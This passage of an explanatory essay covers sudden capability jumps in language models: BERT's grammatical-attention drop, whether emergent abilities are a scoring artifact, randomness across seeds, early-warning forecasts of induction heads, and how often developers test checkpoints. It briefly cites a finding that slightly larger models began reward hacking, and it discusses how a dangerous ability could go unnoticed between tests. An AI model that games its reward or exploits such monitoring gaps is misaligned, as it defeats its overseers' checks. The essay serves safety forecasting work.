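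Grokking also depends on conditions that differ from those of ordinary language-model training. In these experiments, it did not occur without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, the losses on training and test pairs fell together. A language model that sees most of its text only once has much less chance to memorise first and generalise later.

### Blocking an early structure in BERT

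A second case is closer to ordinary language. BERT, an older Google model, is a masked language model, which reads a passage with some tokens hidden and predicts them from the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT models with three random seeds and saw the loss fall steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

Two changes happened in sequence during this drop. At its start, some heads abruptly began to attend along grammatical links. Accuracy then rose sharply on BLiMP, a test in which the model must prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair. To date each change, the researchers looked for the sharpest upward bend in a measure *f*:

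break = the step *t* with the largest value of [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

This rule always picks out a training step, even on a smooth curve, so it doesn't show by itself that a change was abrupt. The better evidence is that the changes were still visible when the researchers used continuous measures, and when they plotted them against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps.

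They then added a penalty for attention along grammatical links, the same kind of intervention that Aoyama and Wilcox used on GPT-2. Reversing the penalty's sign rewarded such attention. These are the results after 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens. GLUE is an average score on language tasks after further training on each.

| Attention along grammatical links | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
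| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Angelica Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, so the models with suppressed attention kept about 70 percent of the ordinary models' margin over guessing. The penalty also discourages a head from using grammatically linked words for any other purpose, which may partly explain why the loss and GLUE scores got worse. The researchers acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

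Suppressing an early structure lowered a later ability, whereas in the HAPAX result, suppressing copying left most abstractive abilities intact. An early jump can therefore be a partial precondition for later abilities or merely precede them.

When grammatical attention was suppressed, the loss dropped earlier, at about 6,000 steps, apparently because the models learned an alternative strategy. Lifting the penalty during that drop produced worse models than lifting it before or after. When the penalty was lifted much later, grammatical attention never rose abruptly. Early suppression made the models slightly better for a while, but the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. Anyone trying to prevent a harmful ability by blocking its precursor would have to expect similar complications, including that the model might learn a substitute nobody was monitoring.

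### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

The main dispute about jumps across model size is over measurement. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that one cannot predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. In one worrying example, cited by Nanda and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found that increasing a model's parameters by as little as 30 percent could lead to reward hacking.

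In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then

exact-match accuracy = *p*^*L*

expected number of wrong tokens = *L* × (1 − *p*)

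For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens on average | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Measured by the middle column, the model improves steadily, but measured by the last column, it seems to have no ability at first and then gain it quickly. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. At an exact-match accuracy of 0.001, a test with 100 questions has about a 90 percent chance of recording no correct answers.

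Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which roughly counts the wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they could see that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities.

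Multiple-choice grading gives each answer full credit or none. If a model's probability for the correct answer out of two options rises from 0.4 to 0.6, its grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, only falls from 0.36 to 0.16. When Schaeffer and colleagues regraded Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the jumps on the tasks they examined disappeared.

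This reply is a strong argument against the claim that a jump in accuracy must reflect a jump inside the model, but the jump in accuracy still matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so someone who needs it to run cares about exact match. The reply also suggests a possible way to forecast the exact-match rate, by extrapolating the accuracy per token and calculating the rate from that. For long answers, the extrapolation must be very precise. If the answer has 100 tokens, an accuracy per token of 0.95 gives an exact-match rate of 0.6 percent, and 0.99 gives 37 percent.

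The smoother measure may also be a poor guide to the ability being forecast. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance improved with scale at first and then levelled off, while exact match jumped. The two measures were only weakly correlated, so a good forecast of one would have been little help in predicting the other. In arithmetic, an answer with a single wrong digit can be off by thousands, so a small edit distance doesn't mean the answer is nearly right.

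Some jumps remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, one of them MMLU. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. The models may have learned the answer format at that point, since a model that can't yet pick an option would score near chance on all three. That would still be a real change, but a less interesting one than the accuracy curve suggests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including the vocabulary a model uses.

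### Why induction heads are not a scoring artifact

The prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights and can take any value from 0 to 1, so the objection that exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden doesn't apply to it. The loss is also continuous, and its curve has a bump when the score rises. The objection does apply to accuracy on repeated random tokens, which is why accuracy rises later than the other measures.

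A subtler version of the objection is that softmax makes an attention weight a nonlinear function of the match score, so the match score itself might change much more gradually. But this nonlinearity is part of the model rather than a choice made in grading it. The model uses the attention weights to make its predictions, so when the weights change abruptly, the predictions do too. Gradual growth in the match score would explain how the abrupt change happens and might help to forecast it, but wouldn't make it an illusion.

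How sharp the change looks still depends on the plot. In a run of 300 billion tokens, a rise between 1 and 2 billion covers a third of 1 percent of a linear axis and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 2 million tokens, the same rise covers about 6 percent and looks like a slope. Neither plot can show what happened between widely spaced checkpoints, and comparisons between model sizes usually have even fewer points. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, tested four GPT-3 models, the largest with 500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

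### Forecasting from the loss or from fine-tuning

If abilities appear when the loss falls below a threshold, developers could forecast them by forecasting the loss, which is much more predictable. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found support for this in small models trained to recall sequences from their context. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but nearly all sizes learned a given skill at about the same loss, roughly 0.065 for one skill and a little above 0.1 for another.

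Induction heads probably don't follow this rule across model sizes. Pythia models of very different sizes form them after about the same number of tokens. Olsson and colleagues observed that larger models' losses fall faster before the phase change, so larger models must have a lower loss than smaller ones when the heads form. In the recall experiment, models of different sizes matched in loss but not in token count. A forecaster would therefore have to know whether a coming ability appears at a similar loss or a similar token count across model sizes.

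This difficulty remains even when average relationships are strong. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between how many bits a model needs per character of text and its benchmark scores, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. Models that predict text better are therefore usually more capable, but forecasts of a single ability at a single moment can still be far off. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats forecasting specific behaviours as a separate problem from forecasting the total loss. One of its examples uses smaller models and early checkpoints to predict which training texts a model will memorise.

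In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that did no better than guessing on a task and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of it. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they fit a curve that predicts when models will manage the task without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, the curve in some cases accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

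Advance notice of four times the compute is useful if a developer has a larger run planned. But Snell and colleagues validated the method on benchmarks where larger public models had already succeeded, and it requires examples of the task. It could help with a specific danger that someone has already thought of and can write test questions for, but like the prefix-matching score, it can't find an ability nobody has named.

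### When chance decides which models succeed

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that models of the same size and training can differ widely in ability, whereas all of these forecasts are based on a more or less fixed level. When researchers trained the same small model many times with different random seeds, the scores on some tasks fell into two groups, one high and one low, with few in between. Larger models landed in the high group more often.

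Variation between seeds can produce a jump even when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose the chance of success is 5, 30, 70 and 95 percent at four model sizes. Averaged over many seeds, performance rises smoothly. But a developer who trains one model at each size sees only a success or a failure each time, and has an 82 percent chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, which could come after the first, second or third size. Repeating the experiment might move the switch, so its position is weak evidence of where one would appear in the next family of models.

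Exact-match scoring does not create the two groups. The paper replaced it with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If the three digits of a sum have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.3 nats, the score is 2.3. On addition problems longer than those in training, the seeds still fell into clusters under this score.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for the same randomness within training runs, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. On some tasks, the ability appeared sharply and at random points in training, when the model learned the attention patterns that the task needs. The circuit involved resembles an induction head in that it must find a few relevant tokens, but the time at which it forms varies with the seed.

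Induction heads are a favourable case for forecasting because they form in nearly every suitable run, at almost the same point regardless of seed. This is probably because copying is useful in much of the training text. An ability that is useful in only a little of the text may depend more on chance. Small trial runs could then estimate the probability that a large run will acquire it, but not when. The final run of an expensive model usually happens once, so its developer could not rely on an average across runs.

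### A forecast tested on new runs

For many proposed warning signs, as for the induction-head signals discussed earlier, nobody has counted the false alarms. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to correct this by committing to a forecasting rule before scoring it on new runs. The rule uses the appearance of the previous-token head to predict when the model will begin to copy.

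Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings and different seeds. Copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The formula based on batch size and context length gives the same prediction for all 30, so it can't explain the differences in timing. The previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before copying emerged. The order in which runs passed it almost exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977).

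A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, had the same rank correlation but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened. In general, a loss threshold can have a high correlation and still give too little notice to act on.

Howe then predicted that copying would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This held in all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. It broke when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A proportional rule fitted better:

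step when copying emerges ≈ 1.19 × step when the alarm sounds

That rule held in five of five new runs at a learning rate that Howe had not tried before.

To count false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. The previous-token alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps with ordinary prediction. In that language, the alarm went off falsely in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Ordinary text is more like this language, because previous-token heads are useful there for more than induction.

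Requiring an early sign of copying as well as the previous-token head removed the false alarms in both languages. The evidence is encouraging but limited, with only ten runs in each language. If the true false-alarm rate were the same in both, zero false alarms in 20 runs would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 14 percent. The models are also very small, and the result comes from one researcher's preprint.

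Public checkpoints are consistent with the order of events. In Pythia, Howe found a clear previous-token head at 1.07 billion tokens, when induction was still almost absent. Both were present at the next checkpoint Howe examined, at about 2.1 billion. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head was present at 1 billion tokens but copying was not. These checkpoints are too far apart to test the factor of 1.19.

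Howe's experiments with grokking show that a good forecast can fail when training changes. The overall size of the weights predicted grokking well in ordinary runs, but it gave no warning when Howe held that size fixed. A forecaster that combined several signals had given 10,400 steps of notice with few false alarms in ordinary runs, but it also failed under this intervention. A direct measure of what the network had learned still gave 16,400 steps of notice, though it was more prone to false alarms. A developer who changes the training method between models could easily lose a warning system that worked on the previous one.

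### How often developers would need to test

A warning sign helps only if someone measures it between its appearance and the event. Suppose a developer tests a model each time the number of training tokens doubles, as Anthropic did when saving its full-scale models in the 2022 study. The expected number of tests within a window is then

tests = log₂(end of window / start of window)

The 2022 window ran from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is one doubling, so it gets about one test. Other changes would get more or fewer:

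| Window | Start and end | Tests at each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking, from the first internal change to the drop in test loss | Epochs 1,400 to 9,400 | 2.7 |
| Phase change in the 2022 models | 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| Steep loss drop in BERT | Steps 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.6 |
| From alarm to copying in Howe's models | Ratio of 1.19 | 0.25 |

With a ratio of 1.19, a test would fall between the alarm and the event only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the developer would see neither at one test and both at the next. To be sure of a test in between, the developer would have to test after about every 19 percent increase in tokens, or four times per doubling. A run from 2 billion to 10 trillion tokens would then need about 49 tests instead of 12.

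Evenly spaced tests can miss sudden changes early in training. One hundred of them in a 10-trillion-token run would be 100 billion tokens apart, so the induction phase change would be over long before the first. Later in training, even spacing works much better than testing at each doubling, which would leave no test between 5 and 10 trillion tokens. A model that gained a dangerous ability at 6 trillion could then train for another 4 trillion before anyone found out. A sensible schedule would use multiplicative steps, such as doublings, early in training and limit the number of tokens between tests later.

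Scoring attention heads on short random sequences takes little compute, so a developer could do it at every saved checkpoint. The developer could run fine-tuning tests and large sets of questions, which take more compute, at wider intervals or when a quicker measure starts to change. Saving checkpoints frequently also lets researchers go back and measure a change they didn't anticipate, although by then the model already has the ability.
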